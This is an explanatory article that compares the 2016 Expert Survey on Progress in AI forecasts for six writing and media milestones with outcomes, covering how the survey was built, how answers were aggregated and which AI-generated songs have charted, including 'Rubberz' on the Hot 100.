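# Expert survey predictions of creative and media AI milestones, scored against outcomes

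## What did the surveys ask, and when does a milestone count as reached?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences estimate when AI will be able to do particular things. AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has run the series since 2016 with academic partners. The series is best known for its questions about human-level AI and human extinction, but it also covers many narrower tasks, or "milestones", such as folding laundry, winning at poker and proving theorems. Six milestones concern writing and media: making a hit song, imitating a particular singer, reading a text aloud like a voice actor, showing a filmed scene from a path the camera never took, writing a bestseller, and writing a good school essay.

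The first respondents answered in May and June 2016. Some of them gave a probability that each milestone would be reached within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so their forecasts can now be compared with outcomes. The comparison depends on who answered, how the survey team worded each milestone, and what counts as evidence that it has been reached. The wording is vague enough on that last point that the same evidence can support two quite different dates.

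### The surveys and their respondents

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first wave, which went to authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), widened the pool from two venues to six. A fourth wave went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives that wave's sample and response rate. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of usable respondents.

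In 2019, a separate group, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, ran a similar survey that is not part of ESPAI. The survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked conference authors about some of the same milestones, including the bestseller and the Top 40 song. It used a looser definition of human-level AI for its main sample.

| Survey | Fielded | Invited | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
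| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, with a correction in March 2020 | 2,652 authors from ICML and NeurIPS 2018 | 524 (20%), of whom 296 analysed |
| ESPAI 2022 | Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors from six venues in 2022; 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 (15%) |
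| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors from the same six venues in 2023; 19,874 addresses | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 analysed |

The 2019 survey's sample shrank mostly because 214 of its 524 respondents skipped the forecasting questions. Zhang and colleagues dropped another 14 whose answers were unintelligible or whose probabilities went down over time. They also recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of those gave answers that the team could match to their earlier ones.

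The surveys had response rates of 10% to 21%, so the people who answered may differ from those who did not. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The respondents were somewhat more junior, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and about 2,700 citations against 4,500. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, and neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, which is some reassurance. The 2019 respondents also had lower publication-impact scores than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities.

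The shortage of industry researchers seems the more serious problem for the media milestones. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. According to Portfolio, the survey team believes the 2024 sample probably underweights frontier AI company staff, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The milestone questions are about what the best-resourced laboratories could do, and the survey is most likely to miss the people with the most direct knowledge of that.

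### How many people stand behind each forecast

Far fewer people answered each milestone question than took the surveys, so the total sample sizes overstate the evidence for any single milestone. In 2016, the team showed each person a random selection of questions to keep the questionnaire to about 12 minutes. Each of the 32 milestones received between 24 and 52 answers, and the six writing and media milestones received between 27 and 43. In 2023, each respondent considered four tasks, and each task received around 250 answers.

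Suppose half of the people who answered a question expected the milestone within ten years. If they were a random sample of the field, the 95% margin of error would be about 19 percentage points for the 27 people who answered the bestseller question, about 15 points for 40 people, and about 6 points for 250. A gap of a year or two between two of the 2016 forecasts could easily be noise.

The team also put the question in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they say how likely the milestone is to be feasible within stated periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the 2016 paper gives the middle period as 25 years). Both framings measure points on the same probability curve, so the answers should agree, but the fixed-years framing has repeatedly produced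 later dates. In 2023, the combined forecast put human-level AI 34 years away among respondents given fixed years and 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

To combine the answers, the team first fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a standard family for waiting times with one parameter for shape and one for scale. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone is feasible within t years, the combined forecast is the plain average over all n respondents:

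F(t) = (F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)) / n

The aggregate median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The respondent median is the middle answer among people who were asked directly for the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Only people in the fixed-probabilities framing got that question, so the respondent median for a 2016 milestone may be based on twenty people or fewer. It also tends to be earlier than the aggregate median, because it leaves out everyone who saw the framing that produces later dates.

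The same answers can reasonably be combined in other ways. Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve from the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter across respondents, arguing that this is less sensitive to outliers. They give 2059 as the 2016 forecast for a bestseller, compared with 2049 in the original paper. The change of method probably explains at least part of that gap. Neither method works well for respondents who think something will never happen, because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually. In 2023 the team entered "never" as 100 million years.

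### The six items

Short labels such as "Top 40 song" omit most of the description that respondents read. The table condenses the 2016 wording, which later ESPAI waves kept with minor edits.

| Item | What the system must do | Answers in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | Compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output the complete song as an audio file | 38 |
| Artist imitation | Produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a particular artist, for example one that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new Taylor Swift song | 41 |
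| Voice actor | Turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener cannot distinguish from a voice actor | 43 |
| New viewpoint | See a short video of a scene and build a 3D model good enough to create a realistic video of it from "a substantially different angle" | 42 |
| Bestseller | Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 27 |
| School essay | Write an essay for a high-school history class that "would receive high grades ..." | 42 |

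The artist-imitation and voice-actor items come closest to describing an experiment, in which qualified listeners try to tell the synthetic recordings from the real ones. But the wording does not specify the number of listeners, the length of the passage, or whether the system must succeed every time or only once. A synthetic voice might pass when reading a paragraph of news but fail when reading a quarrel between two characters in a novel.

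The new-viewpoint item includes the example of reconstructing a walk through a house from a video that took a very different path through it. This is much harder than shifting the camera a little to one side. The wording also specifies that the system do this by building a 3D model. A system that produced a convincing video of the second walk without such a model would not meet the item's wording, even though it would give users everything they might want from it.

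The essay item has become ambiguous since 2016, when plagiarism detectors compared essays with existing texts. Schools later began using software that tries to recognise machine-written prose, and whether an essay must get past that too is open to interpretation. None of the six items excludes human selection, either. A person who generates a hundred songs and keeps the best one has had some part in the result, and the wording does not specify whether that matters.

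The results reached a wider public without some of these conditions. The abstract of the 2016 paper lists essays and a bestselling book among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans", but respondents had considered only whether a system could produce one piece of work of a certain standard.

### No question about pictures or video from text

None of the 32 original milestones involves generating an image or a video from a written description. Only the new-viewpoint item requires the system to output video, and the system starts from existing footage of the same scene. The designers knew about generative image research, since they cited a 2016 paper on generating new examples in the background to the item on learning to recognise an object from a single example, but that item covers only recognition.

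Grace and colleagues developed their questions through interviews with machine learning researchers, so the gap may reflect what specialists found interesting or easy to specify at the time. The gap persisted in the 2023 questionnaire, which added seven tasks. The six described in the main text are building a payment site, fine-tuning a language model, wiring a house, writing a machine learning paper, replicating one, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Portfolio describes the December 2024 wave but does not cover the creative milestones, so it is unclear whether that questionnaire included a picture or video item.

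The 2016 survey contains no forecasts for image and video generators, which are among the most widely used generative AI products. Scores on the six items therefore do not show whether researchers foresaw generative media as a whole.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each milestone would be feasible, not when it would happen. In the 2023 wording, a task is feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". The instructions told respondents to ignore whether a lab would choose to do so. Almost all the questions match those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the 2016 respondents very probably used the same definition.

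A successful public demonstration therefore gives the latest possible date of feasibility. Suppose a company releases a system in June 2025 that meets every condition of a milestone, after nine months of work. The milestone was feasible by September 2024 at the latest, when the company started, and perhaps well before that if nobody had tried. A demonstration by a small firm is even stronger evidence, because the definition concerns what the richest laboratories could do.

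The absence of a demonstration is much weaker evidence, because a laboratory may be able to reach a milestone but have little reason to demonstrate it. It may decline to imitate a famous singer for fear of a lawsuit. It may have a speech system that would fool an expert but never pay for a listening test, because customers don't ask for one. Or its engineers may have more profitable work than building a system that writes novels. Absence is some evidence that a milestone is still out of reach when several well-funded companies compete openly for exactly that capability and still fall visibly short.

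This makes it hard to show that a forecast was too early. If a respondent gave a milestone a high chance by 2026 and nobody has demonstrated it, a defender can always reply that a leading laboratory could have done it. That reply is sometimes right, but it needs evidence of what existing systems can do, such as a blind test that covers most of what the milestone requires.

### "Good enough to reach" the Top 40

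The same difficulty arises a second time in the Top 40 item, because the system only has to compose a song good enough to reach the chart, whether or not the song does.

A song's chart position depends on the performer's fame, the marketing budget, radio play and placement on streaming playlists, as well as the quality of the recording. Many songs that are good enough never chart, and an AI song without a known performer or a label is at a disadvantage. So the absence of an AI song from the Top 40 would not show that AI was unable to meet the milestone.

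Charting would not prove that the milestone had been reached either. A song might climb because listeners were curious about its origin, or because someone ran a campaign to push it up the chart. The system is also supposed to output the complete song as audio, so a hit would not count if software wrote the melody but a human singer recorded the vocal. A chart entry is therefore good evidence only alongside an account of how the song was made.

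The bestseller item works in the same way, with publishers and an author's name in place of labels and a performer's fame. In both items, "good enough" refers to how the public would respond if the work had a fair chance. Blind comparisons with human work that did chart or sell would test this more directly than sales figures do, but they measure preference in a test, which is not the same as what people will pay for or play repeatedly.

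### Strict and lenient readings

There are two reasonable ways to deal with all this, and they can give different answers.

Under the strict reading, a milestone counts as reached only when every condition in its wording has been publicly demonstrated. The voice-actor item requires a test in which expert listeners try to tell the system's speech from that of professional voice actors and score at or near chance. A test with members of the public does not qualify, even if they were completely fooled. For the Top 40 item, the clearest proof would be a song on the chart that a system had produced in full.

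Under the lenient reading, a milestone counts as reached when the evidence makes it likely that a leading laboratory could meet the wording. The test with ordinary listeners counts if the result is strong enough that experts would probably do little better. A system that meets most of the conditions also counts if the missing one seems to need only routine engineering.

The lenient reading is closer to what respondents were asked, because "feasible" describes what a laboratory could do. But it requires a lot of judgement, which knowing the outcome can easily sway. The strict reading is easier to check, and its errors are predictable: it can only date a milestone too late, which makes forecasters look more over-optimistic than they were. A verdict on a forecast is fairly safe when both readings support it, but when they disagree, a single score would hide the fact that the result depends on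 the reading.

Each of the six items therefore gets a date under each reading, which is when the first public evidence that meets the standard appeared, whether a release, a published test or a chart week. The date is not adjusted for the year of work that the definition allows a laboratory, because outsiders seldom know when a project began. If no public evidence met a reading's standard by the end of 2026, the entry is "not shown", which does not mean that the milestone was infeasible.

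Exact dates matter most close to the deadline. The ten-year forecasts of 2016 came due between 3 May and 28 June 2026, depending on the day a respondent answered. Zhang and colleagues point out that if someone gives an event a high chance of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a simple score treats the forecast as a failure, though most people would call it a good one. A full probability curve reduces this problem because it assigns a probability to every date, but with only a ten-year probability, a difference of a few weeks in the date of a demonstration can change the score from a hit to a miss.

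## Which dates did researchers give in 2016?

Most of the 2016 forecasts are close to the ten-year deadline. Among respondents asked to name a year, the median answer was ten years for the hit song, the imitated artist, the voice actor and the new viewpoint, seven for the school essay and thirty for the bestseller. These respondent medians come from AI Impacts' data page for the survey, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Grace and colleagues reported only aggregate medians in their paper, and most of those are later.

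The table counts from the end of May 2016, the midpoint of the fieldwork, and marks the dates that have passed by December 2026.

| Item | Answers | Respondent median | Date | Aggregate median | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 38 | 10 years | May 2026 (passed) | 11.4 years | October 2027 |
| Artist imitation | 41 | 10 years | May 2026 (passed) | 10.8 years | March 2027 |
| Voice actor | 43 | 10 years | May 2026 (passed) | 9 years | May 2025 (passed) |
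| New viewpoint | 42 | 10 years | May 2026 (passed) | 11.6 years | January 2028 |
| Bestseller | 27 | 30 years | May 2046 | 33 years | May 2049 |
| School essay | 42 | 7 years | May 2023 (passed) | 9.6 years | January 2026 (passed) |

Five of the six respondent medians have passed, but only two of the six aggregate medians have. For an AI song good enough for the Top 40, the respondent median passed seven months ago and the aggregate median is ten months away. The forecasts are uncertain by years, so the exact number of months matters little, but whether a milestone looks overdue can depend on which median is used.

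There is also some reason to doubt the four medians of exactly ten years. In the whole survey, 15 of the 32 milestones have a respondent median of ten years, including transcribing speech in a noisy room, assembling any LEGO set and running a fast 5 km race on two robot legs. Respondents are unlikely to have thought all of these equally difficult, and many probably chose a round number to mean "not soon, but not far off". The respondent median is therefore of little use for ranking the milestones, and it puts four of the six dates in the same few weeks of 2026.

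### From three answers to a curve

The aggregate median takes more work, because it starts with a gamma curve fitted to each person's three answers. For a shape k and a scale θ, the curve gives the probability that the milestone is feasible within t years:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t/θ</sup> x<sup>k−1</sup> e<sup>−x</sup> dx

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The expected wait is k × θ years. For a given expected wait, a larger shape k concentrates the probability in a narrower span of years. The fit uses least squares, which chooses the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

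The median Top 40 answers in the fixed-probabilities framing were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. Suppose one person had given all three. The best-fitting curve has a shape of about 3.7 and a scale of about 3.03 years, so the expected wait is 11.2 years. It gives the following probabilities:

| Years from the survey | Stated probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
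| 5 | 10% | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 90% | 92% |

A curve with two adjustable parameters usually cannot pass through three points, so the fitted curve misses each by about two percentage points. It reaches 50% at 10.2 years instead of 10, so fitting explains very little of the gap between the respondent median of 10 years and the aggregate median of 11.4. Most of that gap comes from how the team combined different people's curves.

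### Why averaging moves the date

The point where the averaged curve reaches 50% can fall well away from the middle respondent's answer.

Take three invented respondents whose curves all have the shape just fitted, but who put the 50% point at 8, 10 and 40 years.

| Respondent | Year of 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 12.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 67% | 81% |
| B | 10 | 50% | 66% |
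| C | 40 | 2% | 3% |
| Average | | 39% | 50% |

The respondent median is 10 years, and it would still be 10 if C had said 11 years or 400. C's answer does affect the average. Because C adds almost nothing to the average probability in the first decade, the average doesn't reach 50% until 12.4 years, when A and B are well past their own 50% points.

An early outlier has the opposite effect. If the three people had said 2.5, 10 and 12.5 years, the respondent median would again be 10, but the averaged curve would reach 50% at about 7.6 years.

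Zhang and colleagues published the spread of the 2016 answers for four of the six items. Of the 20 people who named years for the Top 40 item, a quarter thought it would take 20 years or more to reach a 50% chance of the milestone being met, and one answered 50 years. These late answers pull the average later. The 24 answers for the voice-actor item cluster early, with a quarter at five years or less and three quarters at 10.8 years or less. This helps explain why the voice-actor item is the only one of the six whose aggregate median is earlier than its respondent median.

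### Asking for a year or for a probability

The aggregate also includes respondents in the fixed-years framing, who never named a year. On AI Impacts' data page, their median answers are often inconsistent with those of respondents who named one.

| Item | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 5, 10, 20 | 27.5%, 50%, 90% |
| Artist imitation | 5, 10, 20 | 60%, 75%, 99% |
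| Voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 90%, 99% |
| New viewpoint | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 70%, 99% |
| Bestseller | 10, 30, 50 | 1%, 25%, 62.5% |
| School essay | 2, 7, 15 | 25%, 50%, 90% |

For the Top 40 milestone, respondents who named a year gave a 50% chance within ten years. Those who were asked for a probability at ten years gave 27.5%, and did not reach 50% until twenty years. For the bestseller milestone, one group gave a 10% chance within ten years and the other gave 1%.

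The two groups of respondents differ most on the essay item. Among those who named a year, the median date for even odds was 2023, and at least three quarters gave a date within ten years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, by 2036. The survey can therefore support either the claim that researchers expected AI to write good school essays three years before the 2026 deadline or the claim that they thought it unlikely even by then.

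The artist-imitation item differs in the other direction at ten years, with 60% instead of 50%. Respondents gave it more than twice the chance they gave the Top 40 item, which is odd because imitation looks at least as hard. A song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new Taylor Swift song would probably be good enough for the chart. Respondents may have thought that copying a known style, with many examples to learn from, was an easier engineering problem than writing a hit. But among those who named years, the median was the same for both items, which suggests no strong view about which was harder.

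Chance could also explain the difference between the answers to the two song questions. The survey gave each person four of the 32 milestones at random, so mostly different people answered the two questions. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for a median runs roughly from the lower quartile to the upper quartile. For the 18 people who gave a probability for the Top 40 item, the interval is 12% to 78%, which includes the 60% for artist imitation.

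For 15 milestones, the respondents' median answer is exactly ten years. If asking for probabilities instead of dates made no difference, the median probability at ten years would be 50% for each of them. It is lower for seven, exactly 50% for five and higher for three. Stating probabilities therefore tends to lead to later forecasts, at least at ten years, but there are many exceptions.

The difference is clearer at twenty years. At least half of the people who named years for the Top 40, artist-imitation and new-viewpoint items gave each at least a 90% chance by then. Those who stated probabilities gave medians of 50%, 75% and 70% respectively. They thought artist imitation more likely within ten years than the first group did, but less likely within twenty. People who name years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance seem to keep the three years fairly close together, so their probabilities rise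 more steeply over time.

AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* (2017) summarises the answers to both song questions as suggesting that the milestones were likely within ten years and quite likely within twenty. That summary fits the answers about imitating an artist, but not those about the Top 40 song, which were a 27.5% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty.

### Medians and means at ten years

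The ten-year probabilities are the easiest part of the survey to check now, but they also depend on whether the answers are summarized by the mean or the median. Zhang and colleagues give both for four items.

| Item | People giving probabilities | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 18 | 12% | 27.5% | 78% | 42% |
| Voice actor | 19 | 25% | 50% | 70% | 51% |
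| Bestseller | 12 | 1% | 1% | 41% | 19% |
| School essay | 22 | 12% | 25% | 60% | 36% |

The means are higher wherever a minority was much more confident than everyone else. At least a quarter of the Top 40 group gave that milestone a chance of 78% or more within ten years. Such high estimates raise the average of the curves but have little effect on the median.

This explains much of the published Top 40 date. Fitting a gamma curve to the median answers in each framing and averaging the two curves gives a 50% chance a little before 13 years. The published aggregate median is earlier, at 11.4 years, mainly because respondents in the fixed-years framing gave the milestone an average chance of 42% at ten years, well above their median. The framing therefore makes the date later, but a confident minority of respondents partly offsets the delay.

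The data page gives the middle period in the fixed-years framing as 20 years, but the 2016 paper gives it as 25. The questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, has 20 for all 32 milestones. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 paper, give 20 as well, so the 25 is probably a mistake in the paper's text. If the calculation had also used 25, the fitted curves would have risen too slowly and the aggregate dates would be somewhat too late, but the ten-year answers would be unaffected.

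### Three dates for the same bestseller

The bestseller item shows how far the method alone can move a forecast. The 2016 answers give three different dates:

| Method | Years from the survey | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent median, from people who named a year | 30 | 2046 |
| Average of everyone's curves, in the 2016 paper | 33 | 2049 |
| Median shape and median scale, in the 2019 study's re-analysis | about 43 | 2059 |

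The researchers' views did not change between the first row and the last. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that their median-parameter method forecasts more accurately than averaging, and add that it is simpler to compute. It also avoids averaging's known tendency to pull the combined probabilities towards the middle of the range.

The method has a weakness of its own. The median shape may come from one person and the median scale from another, and the two together can describe a forecast that nobody made. Three more invented respondents show how:

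| Respondent | Shape | Scale (years) | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| F | 6 | 8 | 45 |
| Median shape and median scale | 5 | 6 | 28 |

Two of the three people predict a 50% chance within about ten years, but the combined forecast doesn't reach 50% until 28 years. Averaging their probability curves instead would give about 14 years.

Something like this may have happened with the 2016 data. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, the median answer was ten years among respondents who named a year, and a 50% chance at ten years among those who gave probabilities. Averaging the curves gave 8.8 years, or early 2025. The re-analysis by Zhang and colleagues gives late 2033, long after the ten-year mark indicated by both medians. For winning the World Series of Poker, the change of method moves the date from early 2020 to mid-2021. The re-analysis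 gives a later date in all three cases, so a reader comparing its dates with those in the 2016 paper could mistake a change of method for a change of opinion.

The earliest and latest bestseller dates are 13 years apart, which is less than the uncertainty from the small sample. Fifteen people named a year, and their answers for a 50% chance ranged from 10 to 90 years. The median was 30 years, with a confidence interval of roughly 12.5 to 50 years, or 2029 to 2066. That interval is too wide to justify quoting any of the three dates to the year.

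All of these dates are far beyond 2026, so the bestseller is not yet overdue by any of them. The choice between median and mean matters more for the ten-year forecast, where the median answer was a 1% chance that AI could write a bestseller by mid-2026 and the mean was 19%. If AI could do so by then, the mean was closer to the outcome.

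## Can AI make a song good enough for the US Top 40?

As far as anyone has reported, no AI-generated song had reached the US top 40 by December 2026, but one had come fairly close. "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, peaked at No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100 in the summer of 2026, and a music generator probably made most or all of it. "US Top 40" most naturally means the first forty places on the Hot 100, the main US singles chart. Whether the milestone counts as reached depends on how much weight a No. 58 peak deserves and how much of the work people are allowed to do.

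### From written notes to finished recordings

Most composing software in 2016 could not meet the requirement to output a complete song as audio, because it produced notes for people to play and sing. That September, Sony's research laboratory in Paris released "Daddy's Car", a song in the style of the Beatles. Software generated the tune, but a French musician, Benoît Carré, wrote the lyrics and arranged and produced the recording.

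Generating sound directly is harder, because a recording contains far more information than a score. CD-quality audio stores 44,100 measurements per second for each channel, or almost 8 million per channel for a three-minute song. DeepMind's WaveNet, also from September 2016, predicted audio one measurement at a time. It could produce a few seconds of convincing piano music, but nothing with the structure of a song. OpenAI's Jukebox, released in 2020 and trained on 1.2 million songs, could generate singing, and users could choose the lyrics, the genre and an artist to imitate. But a minute of music took about nine hours to compute, and the songs rarely had a repeated chorus.

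Jukebox compressed the audio before modelling it, and later systems generally do the same. An encoder network turns the recording into a much shorter sequence of codes, each of which stands for a brief slice of sound. In MusicGen, an instrumental generator that Meta published in 2023, one second of audio goes from 32,000 measurements to 200 codes. A language model, similar to the ones behind chatbots, then learns to predict each code from the codes before it and from a text, such as a description of the style. If the codes are c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>T</sub> and the text is w, the model assigns a whole song the probability

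P(c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>T</sub> | w) = P(c<sub>1</sub> | w) × P(c<sub>2</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>, w) × … × P(c<sub>T</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>T−1</sub>, w)

To make a new song, the system draws one code after another from these probabilities, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. The output can include singing if the text includes lyrics and the training recordings include singing. Other generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise across the whole compressed recording and gradually removes it, guided by the text. Both methods involve chance, so the same request gives a different song each time, and a user can make dozens and keep the best.

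Suno made AI generation of complete songs with vocals widely available in December 2023, and Udio followed in April 2024. Neither company has published much about how its models work. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) cites a Suno pitch deck, obtained by Billboard, which said the company was producing 7 million songs a day. By 2026, smaller competitors had also appeared, including Treblo, the generator used to make "Rubberz".

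### Why a download chart shows so little

Billboard compiles the Hot 100 every week from US streams, radio airplay and sales across all genres. A stream by a paying subscriber counts for more than a free one, as Engadget's *YouTube will once again be part of Billboard chart calculations in 2027* (2026) explains. A song therefore needs a large audience to chart, and radio play helps. AI acts first appeared on charts that measure much less than the Hot 100 does.

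The best-known example is "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, which reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. That chart counts only paid downloads in one genre, though most people now stream music. About a thousand sales are enough to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At $1.29 each, a thousand downloads would cost less than $1,300, so a small group of fans can get a song onto the chart. Breaking Rust also had a modest streaming audience. Thubron, in *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one*, reports that the act entered the Emerging Artists chart at No. 9 after 1.6 million US streams.

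It is also unclear how much of "Walk My Walk" a person made. The credits name Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as songwriter, but TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* found that name linked only to another AI project. Breaking Rust has not said whether it used AI. Journalists inferred that it did from the lack of an identifiable singer and the artificial-looking videos.

Xania Monet is better documented and had a broader audience. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs. VICE's *At Least One AI Generated Artist Has Appeared on the Billboard Charts* reports that Monet reached No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs and No. 20 on Hot R&B Songs, then debuted at No. 30 on Adult R&B Airplay in November 2025. That debut made Monet the first known AI artist on a Billboard radio chart, so station programmers as well as fans had chosen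 the music. Her songs had drawn 44.4 million US streams by then, according to TechRound, and the label Hallwood Media signed her to a multimillion-dollar deal. But these are all genre charts, and the No. 20 R&B song of the week can be far outside the national top 40.

In April 2026, "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose topped the iTunes download charts in the US and worldwide, as Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) reported. These charts cover more than a single genre, but they still count only downloads. The song succeeded largely because of TikTok, where users put it in nearly 300,000 videos. Afisha Daily's *ИИ-песня заняла первое место в чарте iTunes*, a Russian summary of a Forbes report, adds that IngaRose's account credits the music to Suno and the lyrics to a human. Many of the TikTok users praised the lyrics.

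None of these cases comes near the milestone's standard. They do show that some listeners will pay for AI songs and play them repeatedly.

### "I Run" and the missing chart entry

"I Run", a dance track by the British act Haven, was probably the first song with an AI vocal to come close to entering the Hot 100. It spread on TikTok in autumn 2025 and reached No. 11 on Spotify's US chart, according to Hit Channel's *David Guetta Ignites HAVEN’s Viral Hit “I Run” Remix*. Listeners noticed that the female voice sounded like the R&B singer Jorja Smith, who was not involved in the song. According to Her Campus' *“I Run” Away from AI*, Haven said the voice was his own, heavily processed, and his co-producer confirmed that the software they used was Suno.

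Smith's representatives complained, and streaming services removed the track. Chart compilers in the UK and the US also disqualified it, according to Music Week's *Major labels and independents unite on chart eligibility rules*. Haven then rereleased it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. The new version passed 100 million streams and topped the US dance radio chart in February 2026, although Headline Planet's *HAVEN. & Kaitlin Aragon's "I Run" Earns #1 On Dance Radio Chart* (2026) shows that reaching number one took only about 669 plays in a week.

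The original left the charts because of a complaint, while its audience was still growing, and the same song did well with another voice. Its disappearance is therefore not evidence about its quality. The case is good evidence that a song with an artificial vocal can become a hit. It is weak evidence about whether AI can compose a hit, which the milestone requires, because as far as anyone has established, Suno supplied only the voice.

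### "Rubberz"

Fenix Flexin released "Rubberz" on 5 June 2026. It sounds like 1980s British synth-pop, unlike his earlier work, and listeners suspected AI almost at once. He and his producer, Purps on the Beat, denied it. Brooks, in *On America's First AI-Generated Chart Hit*, reports that the song had climbed the Hot 100 for seven weeks when it was at No. 58 in early August, so it first appeared on the chart in the second half of June.

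On 30 July the producer Medasin challenged the denials with a breakdown of the song, which Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) describes. He reproduced the vocal style in Treblo, showed that the software repeatedly produced phrases from the lyrics, and pointed out that the filename of an early snippet contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. Fenix Flexin responded by posting the song's separate instrument and vocal tracks. Medasin then showed that a producer can easily extract such tracks from a finished recording.

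On 3 August Treblo released a tool for detecting its own output, and the tool rated "Rubberz" "very likely Treblo". The company claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 other tracks would get that result. If the figure is right, the result is strong evidence that Treblo was used to make the song, but it doesn't show how much of the song Treblo generated. Treblo's co-founder, Ryan Tremblay, who had a commercial reason to claim a hit, said that his service had likely generated the whole track, according to Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce*.

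On 7 August, Fenix Flexin changed his position and accepted that AI was involved, but said it had nothing to do with the recording process, according to XXL's *Fenix Flexin Insists He Never Denied Using AI to Create ‘Rubberz’*. The musicians interviewed for POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) all believed that he had used AI, but disagreed about how much. It seems most likely that AI generated the whole song, including the words. The main evidence is what Medasin found in the lyrics. The original Treblo session would prove it, but nobody has published it.

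Most accounts, including Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI*, call "Rubberz" the first fully AI-generated track on the Hot 100. Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) had said in March that AI songs were already on "the Billboard top 100 charts", but it named no song and probably meant Billboard's charts in general. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* also gives the song's peak as No. 58, and no later report puts "Rubberz" or any other AI song higher.

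People still contributed a lot to this song. Fenix Flexin co-founded the well-known rap group Shoreline Mafia and released the song through Empire, an established independent label. Someone also chose this output over whatever else the software produced. An anonymous uploader would probably have had no success with the same audio file.

### National charts outside the US

AI songs have climbed higher in other countries. In August 2024 the German producer Butterbro reached No. 48 on Germany's singles chart with "Verknallt in einen Talahon". He wrote the words, and Udio generated the music and the voice. The song joked about a type of young man who was then an internet meme, so it may have charted as a novelty. In January 2026 "Jag vet, du är inte min", released under the name Jacub, topped Spotify's chart in Sweden. The Swedish branch of IFPI, the international recording industry body, kept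 it off the official national chart because AI had made most of it. The song's producers said experienced songwriters had shaped it.

The strongest foreign case is "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by the project Meomuru. On 13 November 2026 it reached No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, Korea's largest music streaming platform, and it stayed there for more than a week. Meomuru has no famous singer. The song came out in June, spread as background music for short videos, and was at No. 29 by early October. On its way to the top it passed new singles by girl groups whose fans stream them devotedly. Curiosity about AI can't easily explain such a slow rise, especially since many listeners learned only afterwards that the singer was artificial (The Korea Times, *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts*, 2026).

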